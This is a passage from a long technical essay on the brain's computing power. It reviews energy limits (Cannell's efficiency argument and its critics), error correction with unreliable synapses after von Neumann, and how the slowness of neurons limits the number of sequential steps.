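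Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He says the arguments he finds most persuasive are about how much energy cells dissipate, and that they depend little on Landauer's principle. The bound is more than four orders of magnitude above the top of his main range, so it excludes only extreme estimates.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

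Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, reached a very different conclusion about the brain's efficiency in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He wanted to know how much computers could still improve after matching the brain. He compares the brain with the best possible conventional computer. A conventional computer, in this sense, turns all the energy representing a bit into heat whenever it discards that bit. Today's chips do this, and he thinks brains do too.

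His argument begins with reliability. A device holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and thermal motion sometimes pushes it over. For a barrier of height E, the probability of an error is roughly

p = e^(−E/kT).

With E = kT ln 2, this probability is one half, so the device's output is random. A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10^-20 joules), about five times the Landauer limit, fails once or twice in a hundred attempts. At 1 electronvolt, about fifty times the limit, failures are rarer than one in 10^16. Cannell takes 0.1 to 1 electronvolt as the practical energy of a bit.

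Synapses need more energy because they work with graded signals, whose strength depends on the number of charge carriers, such as ions. If N carriers each cross or fail to cross at random, the number that cross varies by about √N. A precision of b bits means distinguishing 2^b levels, which therefore takes about 2^(2b) carriers. For 8 bits this is about 65,000, and Cannell's fuller calculation gives 100,000. At slightly less than 0.1 electronvolts each, 100,000 carriers use about 10^-15 joules per operation. If the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 such operations a second, its synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

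Cannell notes that a typical synaptic transmission moves about this many ions across the receiving membrane. Lennie's energy budget is roughly consistent with this, since 1.6 × 10^-14 joules is the energy supplied by about 160,000 ATP molecules, enough to pump out about 500,000 sodium ions.

The choice of 8 bits is less well supported. Cannell bases it partly on artificial networks, which need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, but the measurements he cites from hippocampal synapses average about 5 bits. A 5-bit signal needs only about 1,000 carriers, 64 times fewer than an 8-bit signal. He replies that the average energy depends mostly on the most precise synapses, because the number of carriers grows exponentially with precision. Even so, a synapse that often fails to release any transmitter can't deliver 8 bits of precision with each spike, however precisely it stores its weight.

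The last part of Cannell's argument treats a wire as a chain of segments about 1 nanometre long, roughly the size of an electron's wave at these energies. Each segment dissipates one bit's worth of energy when it passes a bit to the next. At 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per nanometre, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Wires in real chips use about the same. The brain has roughly a billion metres of axons and dendrites, and if they carry an average of 10 bits a second, they need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

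Together, synapses and wires would need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. The brain has about 10 watts available as ATP, so Cannell concludes that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a conventional computer of its size.

He supports this by comparing the brain to graphics chips, which he estimates are one or two orders of magnitude above their limits. If these chips do about as many operations per second as a brain but use 30 times the power, the brain must be closer to the limits than they are. A commenter on the later debate objected that FLOP/s measures results that a chip delivers, while synaptic operations are internal events. Equal counts therefore don't show that a brain and a chip do equal amounts of useful computation.

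Much of Cannell's disagreement with Levy and Calvert comes from their different choices of minimum energy. Cannell's minimum for one synaptic multiplication is more than 300,000 times the Landauer limit.

### Does a reliable bit have to cost more?

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, offered a prize for checking it. The contest drew more than a hundred comments, many from people with training in physics.

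*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by a contestant who writes as DaemonicSigil, disputes the argument about reliability. A high energy barrier protects a bit while a device stores it, but the device can in principle recover the energy that went into the barrier when it lowers the barrier to erase the bit. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the storage was.

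DaemonicSigil also saw no physical reason to multiply with graded signals. A digital device that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases 16 bits. This takes about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse. Cannell answered that this comparison ignores how multipliers work and how much wiring they need. He is right that 0.32 electronvolts is too low for an ordinary circuit, but erasing the 512 bits in Carlsmith's estimate would still take only about 10.

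The result changes if every switch has to dissipate 1 electronvolt. A digital 8-bit multiplier has about 3,000 transistors, so it would use around 3,000 electronvolts, about half as much as the synapse, before counting its wires. The dispute about synapses therefore depends on whether devices can recover the energy of each bit. If they can, a digital circuit could use hundreds of times less energy. Otherwise, graded signals are a sensible choice at 8 bits or less.

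Cannell replied that reversible computers try to do just that, recover the energy of a bit, and that he had always meant to exclude such exotic machines. Another commenter called it misleading to say that the brain is near the thermodynamic limits of computation, and Cannell agreed that he should say "conventional computation" instead.

### Are wires chains of bits?

Moving information requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space, to use DaemonicSigil's example, can carry its data any distance without using energy. Electrical wires do waste energy, but in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, argues that Cannell has misidentified the reason.

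Byrnes considers a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises at one end over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in a small fraction of that time, so the voltage rises almost uniformly along the wire. Landauer's reasoning applies when a device reduces the number of states a system could be in. Neighbouring parts of this wire were never in different states, so passing the signal along erases no information.

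On his account, the waste comes from capacitance. Changing a wire's voltage means moving charge onto it or off it, and for a wire that changes voltage on half of the bits it carries, the energy per bit is

E = ½CV².

A chip wire has a capacitance of at least about 9 × 10^-14 farads per millimetre, and ordinary transistors need about 0.5 volts to switch reliably. These values give 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is at the bottom of Cannell's range. Byrnes thinks the agreement between the two models is a coincidence.

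The distinction matters because a designer can lower the voltage. Byrnes estimates a signal of only 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise in a wire. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so chips use nearly a million times more energy than their wires require, only because their transistors need a stronger signal. Possible remedies include a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor and mechanical switches that respond to much lower voltages. Byrnes thinks several of these are physically sound, but he doesn't expect chip makers to adopt them soon.

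Capacitance also explains why axons use about as much energy as chip wires, a similarity Cannell found striking. The earlier figures for a typical cortical axon imply that recharging one millimetre after a spike takes about 2 million ATP molecules, or 200 femtojoules. If a spike carries 10 bits, as Christiano estimates, this is 20 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

A commenter called spxtr tested the supposed limit by calculating the losses in a real cable, and Gietelink Oldenziel reproduces the calculation in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). The cable is a thick coaxial one, 100 metres long, and it turns about 0.9 watts of a 1-watt signal into heat. By Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the remaining signal could still carry 1.6 × 10^11 bits a second. The loss is therefore about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than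 the lowest figure in Cannell's range.

Cannell replied that working coaxial equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules, and that he had been describing the microscopic wires inside chips, where such a thick cable would never fit. But 1 to 5 femtojoules is also below 10, so the limit still isn't universal, and spxtr pointed out that these figures include the electronics at both ends. The point about chips is fair, but it makes the limit a trade-off between energy and space. Cannell later regretted using the word "fundamental", and he allowed that carbon nanotube wires might use about a thousand times less energy.

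### Why move so many ions?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had estimated the brain's energy use at about six orders of magnitude above the limit, raised a simpler objection. Transmitting one spike across one synapse takes some 10,000 transmitter molecules and moves thousands of ions that the cell has to pump back. Each movement wastes energy, so he could not see how the process could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit.

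Cannell's explanation is that a graded signal needs many carriers to be precise and that a long axon needs many ions to charge it. He also argued that Yudkowsky's estimate depends on the ions pumped along each stretch of axon, and that the energy this takes matters only for conventional, irreversible machines. Yudkowsky replied that this did not explain why the job needs such redundancy. Cannell's explanation does account for the redundancy in a synapse that computes with ions. But eight reliable two-state devices can hold the same 8 bits for which the synapse needs 100,000 carriers, so the redundancy results from the kind of signal the brain uses.

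Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing the limit on a cable. He wrote in the award announcement that he had become "much more skeptical" and that Cannell's model of wires "seems likely invalid". He described himself as a layman and gave the prizes for new technical arguments, so his verdict is weaker evidence than the calculations. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

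### Physical limits and engineering limits

Thermodynamics alone would allow computation with far less energy than the brain uses. A digital multiplier that erased 512 bits at the Landauer limit would use 1.5 × 10^-18 joules, about 10,000 times less than one synaptic transmission, and a reversible multiplier could use even less.

The brain does much better when compared with other devices that compute with noisy carriers and discard their energy. It uses about 16 times Cannell's minimum if synapses need 8 bits of precision, or about 1,000 times if 5 bits are enough. In the earlier formula, C / C_lim for energy per operation is between about 16 and 1,000, and C_lim / C_free is at least 10 and probably several hundred.

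Engineers cannot yet use most of that room for improvement. According to Carlsmith, the energy that chips use to erase a bit will probably level off at 10^3 to 10^5 times the limit. Frank estimates that reversible computing has received only tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing, and that it may need decades more even after researchers solve its basic problems.

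Cannell's practical claim about memory holds despite the criticism of his model, because it depends only on the measured energy use of real wires. If a chip stored a brain's worth of weights, about 10^15 bits, in a separate memory 3 centimetres away, reading them all once would take 3,000 joules at 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, 15,000 times the power of a brain, which stores its weights in the synapses that use them.

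## What does it cost to compute with unreliable synapses and neurons?

A transistor almost never produces the wrong output, but a synapse may fail to transmit most of the spikes that reach it. A brain made of such parts can still behave reliably if it uses extra neurons and synapses to correct errors. A machine with reliable parts could do without them. How much it would save depends on how noisy the brain's parts are and how many of them exist only to counter the noise.

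### Where the noise comes from

When a spike reaches a synapse, calcium enters the axon's ending and makes vesicles, small packets of transmitter, more likely to fuse with the cell membrane and empty into the gap. This process is random, and according to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, most synapses release no transmitter about half the time.

*Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* (Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues, 2022) measured release at single synapses in slices of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. The researchers gave neurons a protein that glows when it binds glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, then triggered one spike at a time and watched the axon's endings. With calcium at 1 millimolar, close to the level in a living brain, the average synapse responded to 26% of spikes. At 4 millimolar it responded to 87%, so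 experiments that use extra calcium make synapses look more reliable than they are. At 2 millimolar, some synapses responded to 17% of spikes and others to 99%. Neighbouring synapses on the same axon failed independently, which suggests that the spikes arrived but release failed.

Two connected neurons usually share several synapses, so the connection fails less often than each synapse does. *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis* simulates cortical connections as three to five synapses, each with a release probability of 0.3 to 0.5. With these values, all the synapses in a connection fail together between 3% and 34% of the time.

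Human synapses may be much more reliable. *Ultrastructural membrane dynamics of mouse and human cortical synapses* cites failure rates of 0% for synapses between pyramidal neurons in human cortex and 25% in mice. This may be partly because one human synapse can release several vesicles at once. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives about six working release sites per contact in human cortex and 1.6 in rats. These figures come from recordings, described in *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, of pyramidal cells connected to inhibitory neurons.

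If each of six sites releases a vesicle with a probability of 0.5, close to the value that *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors* reports for sites in the prefrontal cortex, all six fail only 1.6% of the time. The number of vesicles still varies, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so the synapse rarely fails but the size of its signal is imprecise. The human evidence is limited because it comes from tissue that surgeons remove while treating epilepsy or tumours, and recordings from such tissue are rare (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025, *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*).

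Noise also arises inside neurons, where ion channels open and close at random. This noise matters most in thin axons, where a few channels can noticeably change the voltage, and it limits how thin an axon can be. In simulations of an axon 0.2 micrometres thick, channel noise shifted a spike's arrival time by as much as milliseconds over longer distances, but fewer than 3% of spikes failed to arrive.

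When an animal sees the same picture many times, a neuron in its cortex fires a different number of spikes each time. For many neurons, the variance in this count is at least as large as its mean. If spikes came at random, the two would be equal, and a neuron that averages 10 spikes would typically vary by about 3. Some of this variation is probably signal, because the animal's attention changes between trials and the neuron also responds to activity elsewhere in the brain. An efficient code would also look random to an observer who can't decode it.

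Finally, neurons die. Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997) counted neurons in 94 human brains and found about 10% fewer in the cortex at age 90 than at age 20. The cortex loses roughly 80,000 neurons a day and replaces few if any of them. Protecting against this loss takes few resources, however. If ten neurons could do the same job and each had an independent 10% chance of dying, all ten would die in only one case in 10^10. Unreliability therefore uses up resources mainly through noise in living cells.

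### Voting and bundles of wires

John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures 1952, published 1956) showed how to build a reliable machine from parts that make random errors. The parts are gates, each of which computes a simple logical function of inputs that are either on or off. Each gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others.

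Without correction, small errors eventually destroy all information. If a circuit passes a bit through s gates in a row, the probability that the bit is still correct is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s.

With an error rate of 1%, this falls to 57% after 100 steps, which is little better than guessing.

One remedy is to build three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote. The vote is wrong when at least two copies are wrong. If each copy errs with probability η, this happens with probability

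3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

An error rate of 1% becomes 0.0298%, or about 0.03%. But the gate that counts the votes can also fail, so the full error rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the voting gate also errs 1% of the time, the result is wrong 1.03% of the time, so voting hasn't helped. A circuit with a single output wire can't be more reliable than its last gate. Repeated voting can still stop errors from accumulating if each gate's error rate, ε, is below 1/6. For small ε, the error rate of the result settles near ε + 3ε². When ε is 1/6 or above, it approaches one half.

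Voting in this way also requires a very large number of gates. Von Neumann's proof for arbitrary circuits requires an error rate below 0.73% and triples the number of gates for every step in the computation. At 160 steps, this multiplies the number of gates by 2 × 10^76.

He avoided both problems by replacing every wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. He also replaced each gate with N parallel gates, each taking one wire from each incoming bundle. This step can add errors, since an error on either of two incoming wires may make a gate's output wrong.

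A restoring stage then removes most of the errors. In its simplest form, the wires are shuffled and each gate takes a majority vote of three of them. If 10% of the wires are wrong, about 2.8% are wrong after one round and 0.23% after two, not counting new errors from the voting gates. The shuffling is needed because the vote works only if the three wires' errors are independent.

For his numerical results, von Neumann used gates that are on unless both inputs are on. With a restoring stage, this design needs 3N gates for each original gate. If the gates err more than 1.07% of the time, no bundle is large enough to make the computation reliable. The table gives the chance that one such operation fails when each gate errs 0.5% of the time. Its values come from a corrected edition, whose editor recalculated them from von Neumann's formula.

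| Wires in a bundle | Von Neumann's value | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^-2 | 3.0 × 10^-2 |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10^-3 | 3.1 × 10^-3 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^-6 | 6.1 × 10^-6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^-10 | 2.9 × 10^-10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^-19 | 9.2 × 10^-19 |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10^-23 | 5.5 × 10^-23 |

The first thousand wires achieve very little, but beyond that each further thousand cuts the failure rate roughly tenfold.

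Von Neumann also applied the scheme to the brain. He assumed 10^13 components, counting synapses as well as neurons, each acting 10 times a second, and asked for no more than one serious error in 10,000 years. This would take bundles of about 23,000 wires. Allowing an error every six months would reduce the number only to 19,000. If the brain worked this way, it would need tens of thousands of times as many parts as a machine with perfect gates doing the same job.

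Von Neumann doubted that the brain uses his scheme for computing with unreliable parts. The scheme follows a fixed plan taken from mathematical logic, whereas nervous systems seem more flexible, mix electrical and chemical signals, and take far fewer steps in a row than a computer would. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than real brains could be expected to have.

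### How much redundancy is necessary?

Later work separated the redundancy that noise makes unavoidable from the redundancy of von Neumann's particular design. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) gives the general result that replacing each gate in a circuit of N perfect gates takes a number of noisy gates proportional to log(N/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Logarithms grow slowly, so a much longer computation needs only slightly more redundancy. Von Neumann's bundles follow the same rule, with about 500 wires per unit of the natural logarithm, which is about 49 in his brain example. The factor of 500 comes from his design and from gates whose error rate is nearly half the maximum.

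The logarithmic factor is unavoidable for some functions. Dobrushin and Ortyukov (1977) gave a proof in *Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Self-correcting Arrangements of Unreliable Functional Elements*, but Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, found two questionable steps and gave a new proof. Their example is parity, meaning whether an odd number of inputs are on. Changing any one input changes the answer, so the circuit has to read every input correctly.

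The new proof keeps the first step of Dobrushin and Ortyukov's argument, which treats some of a gate's errors as errors on its input wires. Suppose each of n inputs travels along m wires and each wire is wrong with probability w. All m copies of an input are wrong with probability w^m, and no later vote can repair that. For the whole answer to be reliable, n × w^m has to be small, which requires

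m > ln n / ln(1/w).

With w at 1%, a million inputs need more than three wires each, and a trillion need more than six.

Most functions are less demanding. Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, proved that many functions, including "almost all" in a technical sense, need only a constant factor more gates when the gates are noisy, however large the circuit. The result for many specific functions is more relevant to brains, because almost all functions of n inputs need about 2^n/n gates even without noise, so no brain could compute them for more than a few dozen inputs.

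Reliability also takes time. *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986) describes a method that alternates computing steps with correcting steps, using three-input gates. If the gates err no more than 1.6% of the time, the computation takes about twice as many sequential steps as it would without noise. Noisier gates need more correcting steps, and the method stops working at an error rate of about 9.6%.

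A synapse that fails half the time is far beyond these limits, but a neuron combines input from thousands of synapses before it produces an output. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends von Neumann's analysis to votes among more than three inputs. For gates with an odd number k of inputs, Evans and Schulman proved an exact limit on the error rate in circuits that use each gate's output only once (as cited in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, 2007). The limit is 1/6 (about 17%) for three inputs, 23% for five, and about ½ − 0.63/√k for large k, which gives 49.4% for 10,000 inputs. Reliable computation with very noisy neurons is therefore possible in theory, because a cell that sums thousands of inputs computes and corrects errors in the same step.

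### Averaging over many neurons

Von Neumann's gates handle yes-or-no answers, but much of the brain's work involves quantities, such as the direction of a moving object. The simplest way to represent a quantity with noisy neurons is to average many neurons that carry the same signal. The error falls only with the square root of the number of neurons, so halving the error takes four times as many.

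A neuron that fires randomly at 10 spikes a second fires 1 spike on average in a tenth of a second, give or take 1, so that count is a very poor estimate of its rate. A hundred such neurons give the rate to within 10%, and getting to within 1% takes 10,000. Seven reliable on-off wires can distinguish 128 levels, which is about the same precision as 10,000 neurons. Each further doubling of precision takes one more wire or four times as many neurons.

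Neurons can also share noise, and averaging doesn't remove the shared part. If σ is one neuron's typical error and ρ is the correlation between any two neurons' errors, the square of the typical error in the average of N neurons is

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

The variance of the average can't fall below ρσ², however large N becomes. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) recorded pairs of neighbouring neurons in an area of monkey cortex that responds to motion and found an average correlation of about 0.12. At that correlation, 100 neurons are as precise as 7.8 independent ones, and a million are as precise as 8.3.

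A brain can sometimes cancel shared noise. If a fluctuation makes neurons that prefer leftward motion and neurons that prefer rightward motion all fire more, subtracting one group's activity from the other's removes it. The limit applies when shared noise looks exactly like a change in the signal. Shared errors are also a problem for von Neumann's bundles, whose failure rates fall so steeply only if the gates' errors are independent.

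### Codes that correct errors

Averaging is a wasteful code because every neuron carries the same message. Engineers protect messages with less redundancy by combining the data in several ways, so that most errors produce a pattern no valid message has. Grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that track an animal's position, may use a similar code.

A grid cell fires at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Cells with the same spacing form a group, whose activity shows where the animal is within one repeat of the pattern, but not which repeat it is in. Combining groups with different spacings resolves the ambiguity, much as a number can be worked out from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Suppose three groups repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps along a track. Together they can distinguish 60 positions, because the combination of readings doesn't repeat until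 step 60. Each extra group multiplies the number of positions while adding only a few cells.

The extra capacity can also correct errors. If we add groups that repeat every 7 and 11 steps but keep the track at 60 steps, no two positions share more than two of the five readings. When one reading is wrong, the true position still matches the other four and no other position matches more than three, so the system can find and correct the error. Thirty cells, one for each step in each group's pattern, are enough for this example.

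In *Grid cells generate an analog error-correcting code for singularly precise neural computation*, Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) analysed a more realistic version, in which every group's reading is slightly wrong and the spacings are not whole numbers. They showed that the error can fall exponentially as neurons are added, instead of with the square root of their number, and that a simple neural network can correct the errors.

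Their work shows that the arrangement of grid cells would support such a code, but not that the brain reads the cells this way. No one has found a comparable code throughout the cortex. If the brain uses such codes widely, it needs far fewer resources to compute reliably than it would with averaging, and reliable parts would save correspondingly less.

### Are most neurons spare copies?

Averaging out noise takes many neurons, but that doesn't mean most of the brain consists of spare copies. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at 2,800 natural images. The responses varied along a very large number of dimensions, with the variance along the nth dimension falling roughly as 1/n, so most of these neurons can't have been copies of a few signals. The earlier finding that thousands of neurons vary along only about ten dimensions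 seems to suggest more copying, but such recordings usually come from animals doing a simple task, which may require the brain to represent only a few things.

Synaptic failure may also be economical. Levy and Baxter, who had worked out the most energy-efficient firing rate, studied failures in *Energy-efficient neuronal computation via quantal synaptic failures* (2002). A neuron sums thousands of inputs, but in each short slot of time its axon can carry no more than H(p) bits, where p is the probability that it is active. Any greater precision in the sum is wasted. If synapses fail with probability f and few inputs are active, the sum carries about ½ log2(1/f) bits about those inputs. Setting this equal to H(p) gives the failure rate at which the sum holds just as much as the axon can send:

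f = 4^(−H(p)).

The formula gives a failure rate of 75% for a neuron active 3.3% of the time, the energy optimum in the earlier example, and 52% for one active 10% of the time. Dürst and colleagues measured a rate of 74% at near-natural calcium levels, very close to the first figure. If this account is right, the brain doesn't need extra synapses to make up for the failures, because the neuron couldn't have passed on the lost information anyway. But human synapses that almost never fail don't fit the formula, unless a different trade-off applies to them.

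Computer models give some support to the idea. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* describes networks that learned both how strong each synapse should be and how reliably it should release neurotransmitter. The networks used most of their energy on a small set of important synapses, and protecting those synapses helped them keep old skills while learning new ones. In the cortical model of *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network*, weak synapses often failed and strong ones did not. Making every synapse reliable increased the number of spikes by 8% to 9% but did not make the network more robust to noise, so the failures in that model needed no correction. The result also suggests that a machine could leave out many weak synapses, whether or not they are reliable.

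Noise may even be useful. It can help a neuron detect a signal that would otherwise be too weak to reach its threshold, though an engineer could instead lower the threshold. Another proposal is that the brain represents uncertainty by sampling, with its activity jumping at random among possible interpretations of what it senses and spending more time on the likelier ones. A machine with reliable parts would have to generate randomness to use this method and would still need many samples, so reliability alone wouldn't save it much.

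Artificial networks learn, as brains do, but run on reliable chips. In a method called dropout, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) switched off a random share of a network's units, often half, at each step of training, and the trained networks made fewer mistakes on new examples. They switched the randomness off once training ended, so a machine can use noise to learn without having to compute with it afterwards.

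Such networks also tolerate imprecise weights. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained language models in which every weight was -1, 0 or 1. From about 3 billion weights upwards, these models performed as well as ordinary ones of the same size. A network with coarse synapses evidently doesn't always need more of them than one with precise synapses.

Artificial neural networks that run on reliable hardware also contain plenty of redundancy. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) removed eight-ninths of the weights from an image-recognition network and retrained the rest without losing accuracy. Hardware noise can't explain those spare weights, but they may have made learning easier. Some of the brain's redundancy could exist for the same reason, and an engineer who wanted a machine that keeps learning might have to preserve that redundancy.

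### How many operations could a reliable machine drop?

Reliable synapses alone would modestly reduce the number of operations. Suppose a neuron averages many inputs that carry the same signal in randomly timed spikes. If each synapse releases one vesicle 26% of the time, the neuron needs 3.8 times as many arriving spikes as it would with perfect synapses, so a machine with perfect synapses could drop 74% of the operations. If each synapse instead has six release sites that each succeed half the time, the neuron needs only 1.17 times as many spikes, and the machine could drop about 14%.

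The larger saving would come from replacing whole pools of neurons. Suppose each pool contains 100 neurons, since shared noise like that in the monkey recordings makes larger pools hardly more reliable. If each neuron has 10,000 synapses and fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, as Carlsmith assumes, the pool performs 10^5 to 10^6 synaptic operations a second. Suppose one reliable unit that sends a new value 100 times a second replaces the pool.

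If each neuron contacts all 100 members of every pool it reaches, its 10,000 synapses lead to only 100 different pools. The reliable unit that replaces a pool then needs 100 connections and performs 10^4 operations a second, 10 to 100 times fewer than the pool. But if the 10,000 synapses lead to neurons with different functions, the unit needs at least 10,000 connections and performs at least 10^6 operations a second. In that case, replacing the pool saves no operations, because the brain's neurons fire so rarely that a pool of 100 sends no more signals than one unit that signals constantly.

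A reliable machine might therefore drop anywhere from almost none to about 99% of the brain's operations. For the brain as a whole, 50% to 90% is a plausible guess, but the evidence for it is weak. The 99% figure depends on a pool size inferred from one area of monkey cortex and on an extreme assumption about wiring. Nobody has measured what fraction of the brain's neurons carry the same signal for reliability, and the fraction probably differs between regions. Von Neumann's factor of tens of thousands would put the share above 99.99%, but it assumes a design that he doubted the brain uses.

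Even dropping 99% of the operations would only reduce Carlsmith's central figure from 10^15 to 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of his main range.

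## What does a brain gain and lose by being slow?

Because neurons are slow, a brain can take only a limited number of steps one after another before the animal has to act. Transistors are about a million times faster, which lets a machine use far fewer parts. Whether it also needs fewer operations than the brain depends on the task.

### How fast neurons signal

A spike lasts about a millisecond and the neuron then has to recover, so even the fastest neurons fire only about 1,000 times a second. Neurons that are strongly active in a task fire about 50 times a second, and Carlsmith estimates that the average rate is 0.1 to 1 times a second. In the simulations of *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration*, the energy a pyramidal neuron used to process each bit rose rapidly above 50 spikes a second.

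Spikes also travel slowly, at speeds that depend on the axon's thickness and on whether it has myelin, a fatty insulating sheath. *PyPNS*, which describes a simulator of nerves outside the brain, gives the expected speed of real axons in metres per second as about 5d with myelin and 2√d without it, where d is the axon's diameter in micrometres. *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing* gives a median diameter of 0.6 to 1 micrometre in the white matter of the human cortex, so a typical myelinated axon there carries spikes at about 3 to 5 metres per second. The often-quoted maximum of 100 metres per second would require an axon 20 micrometres thick, twice the largest size in the brain and spinal cord.

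Signals that spread sideways within the cortex are slower still. *Synaptic connections formed by patchy projections of pyramidal cells* cites estimates of 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second in the visual cortex of cats.

| | Speed (metres per second) | Time to travel 1 centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways within cat cortex | 0.1 to 0.5 | 20 to 100 milliseconds |
| Myelinated axon, 1 micrometre thick | 5 | 2 milliseconds |
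| Fastest axons | 100 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Wire in a computer | 1.5 × 10^8 | 0.07 nanoseconds |

### Why neurons are slow

A neuron's signals depend on ion channels, proteins that open and close by changing shape. Thermal vibration can flip a channel either way, and a change in voltage only alters the probability that it is open, as Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains. A spike therefore can't start until enough sodium channels have opened, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. These channels then block themselves and can't reopen until the voltage has recovered, which limits how soon the next spike can follow.

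The neuron also has to charge its membrane before it fires, which takes roughly the membrane's resistance multiplied by its capacitance. The neuron in Levy and colleagues' model has a capacitance of 300 picofarads, so with a resistance of 50 megaohms, a plausible value for such a cell, charging takes about 15 milliseconds. More open channels would lower the resistance and speed this up, but the cell would have to pump back the extra ions that leaked through them.

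A spike travels by charging one stretch of membrane after another. Sodium entering at one point drives a current through the fluid inside the axon, and this current charges the next stretch until its channels open. Ions carry this current, and the fluid resists it tens of millions of times more strongly than copper would. In a copper wire, electrons drift slowly, but a change in voltage travels as an electromagnetic wave at about half the speed of light.

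Myelin speeds up an axon by reducing its leakage and capacitance, so each stretch charges sooner. According to *Mechanisms of sodium channel clustering and its influence on axonal impulse conduction*, only axons thicker than 0.2 micrometres can be myelinated. Mitochondria, which make most of a cell's ATP, also slow the thinnest axons by taking up much of the space inside them. In a model based on canary brains, *Mitochondria delay action potential propagation* found that spikes can slow to about half their speed as they pass a mitochondrion.

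Doubling the width of an axon without myelin doubles its energy use but makes its spikes travel only about 40% faster, because speed in these axons grows with the square root of width. Thin axons also carry more bits for each unit of energy. Neurons signal using proteins and salty fluid, so they can't come close to electronic speeds, and scarce energy keeps most of them well below the speeds that biology can reach.

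### The hundred-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used these speeds to work out what kind of program a brain could be running. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) restated the argument. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. If a neuron needs 5 to 10 milliseconds to collect its inputs, fire and affect the next neuron, only 50 to 100 sequential steps fit in half a second. A one-gigahertz processor goes through 500 million cycles in that time, and the best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for such tasks.

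The brain must therefore do a great deal in each step. At 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second, it performs 10^11 to 10^13 of them every 10 milliseconds. In *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart accepted that someone could build an ordinary serial computer from neuron-like parts, but said it would be too slow for all but the simplest mental processes. Feldman and colleagues noted that a neuron can send only a few bits in each step. Most of what the brain knows must therefore be in its connections.

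Some recognition takes even fewer steps. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) cites brain signals related to recognition that start 80 milliseconds after a picture appears, which is about eight steps. In very fast visual classification, each participating neuron has time for at most one spike, according to *Evaluating performance of neural codes in model neural communication networks* (2017). But the 2020 study found that recognition can keep developing for up to two seconds when a picture contains barely enough detail to be identified. The brain evidently takes more steps when an image is difficult, perhaps by passing signals through the same areas repeatedly.

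Feldman and Ballard's argument became part of a dispute about connectionism, the view that the mind works as a network of simple units rather than as a program that manipulates symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the constraint "excludes nothing". They argued that symbolic programs can also run in parallel, and that nobody was certain that firing is the relevant step, since chemical processes in dendrites work on many different time scales. The philosophy department of the University of Hong Kong similarly objects that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step, since pressing a print button could be one step or thousands.

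These objections refute the claim that the mind cannot be symbolic, but they are much weaker against a limit on how many spikes can follow one another, because a complicated step made of several spikes takes longer than a simple one. Even if useful steps inside dendrites took only 1 millisecond each, half a second would allow 500 of them, a million times fewer than the processor's cycles in that time.

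### What slow parts rule out

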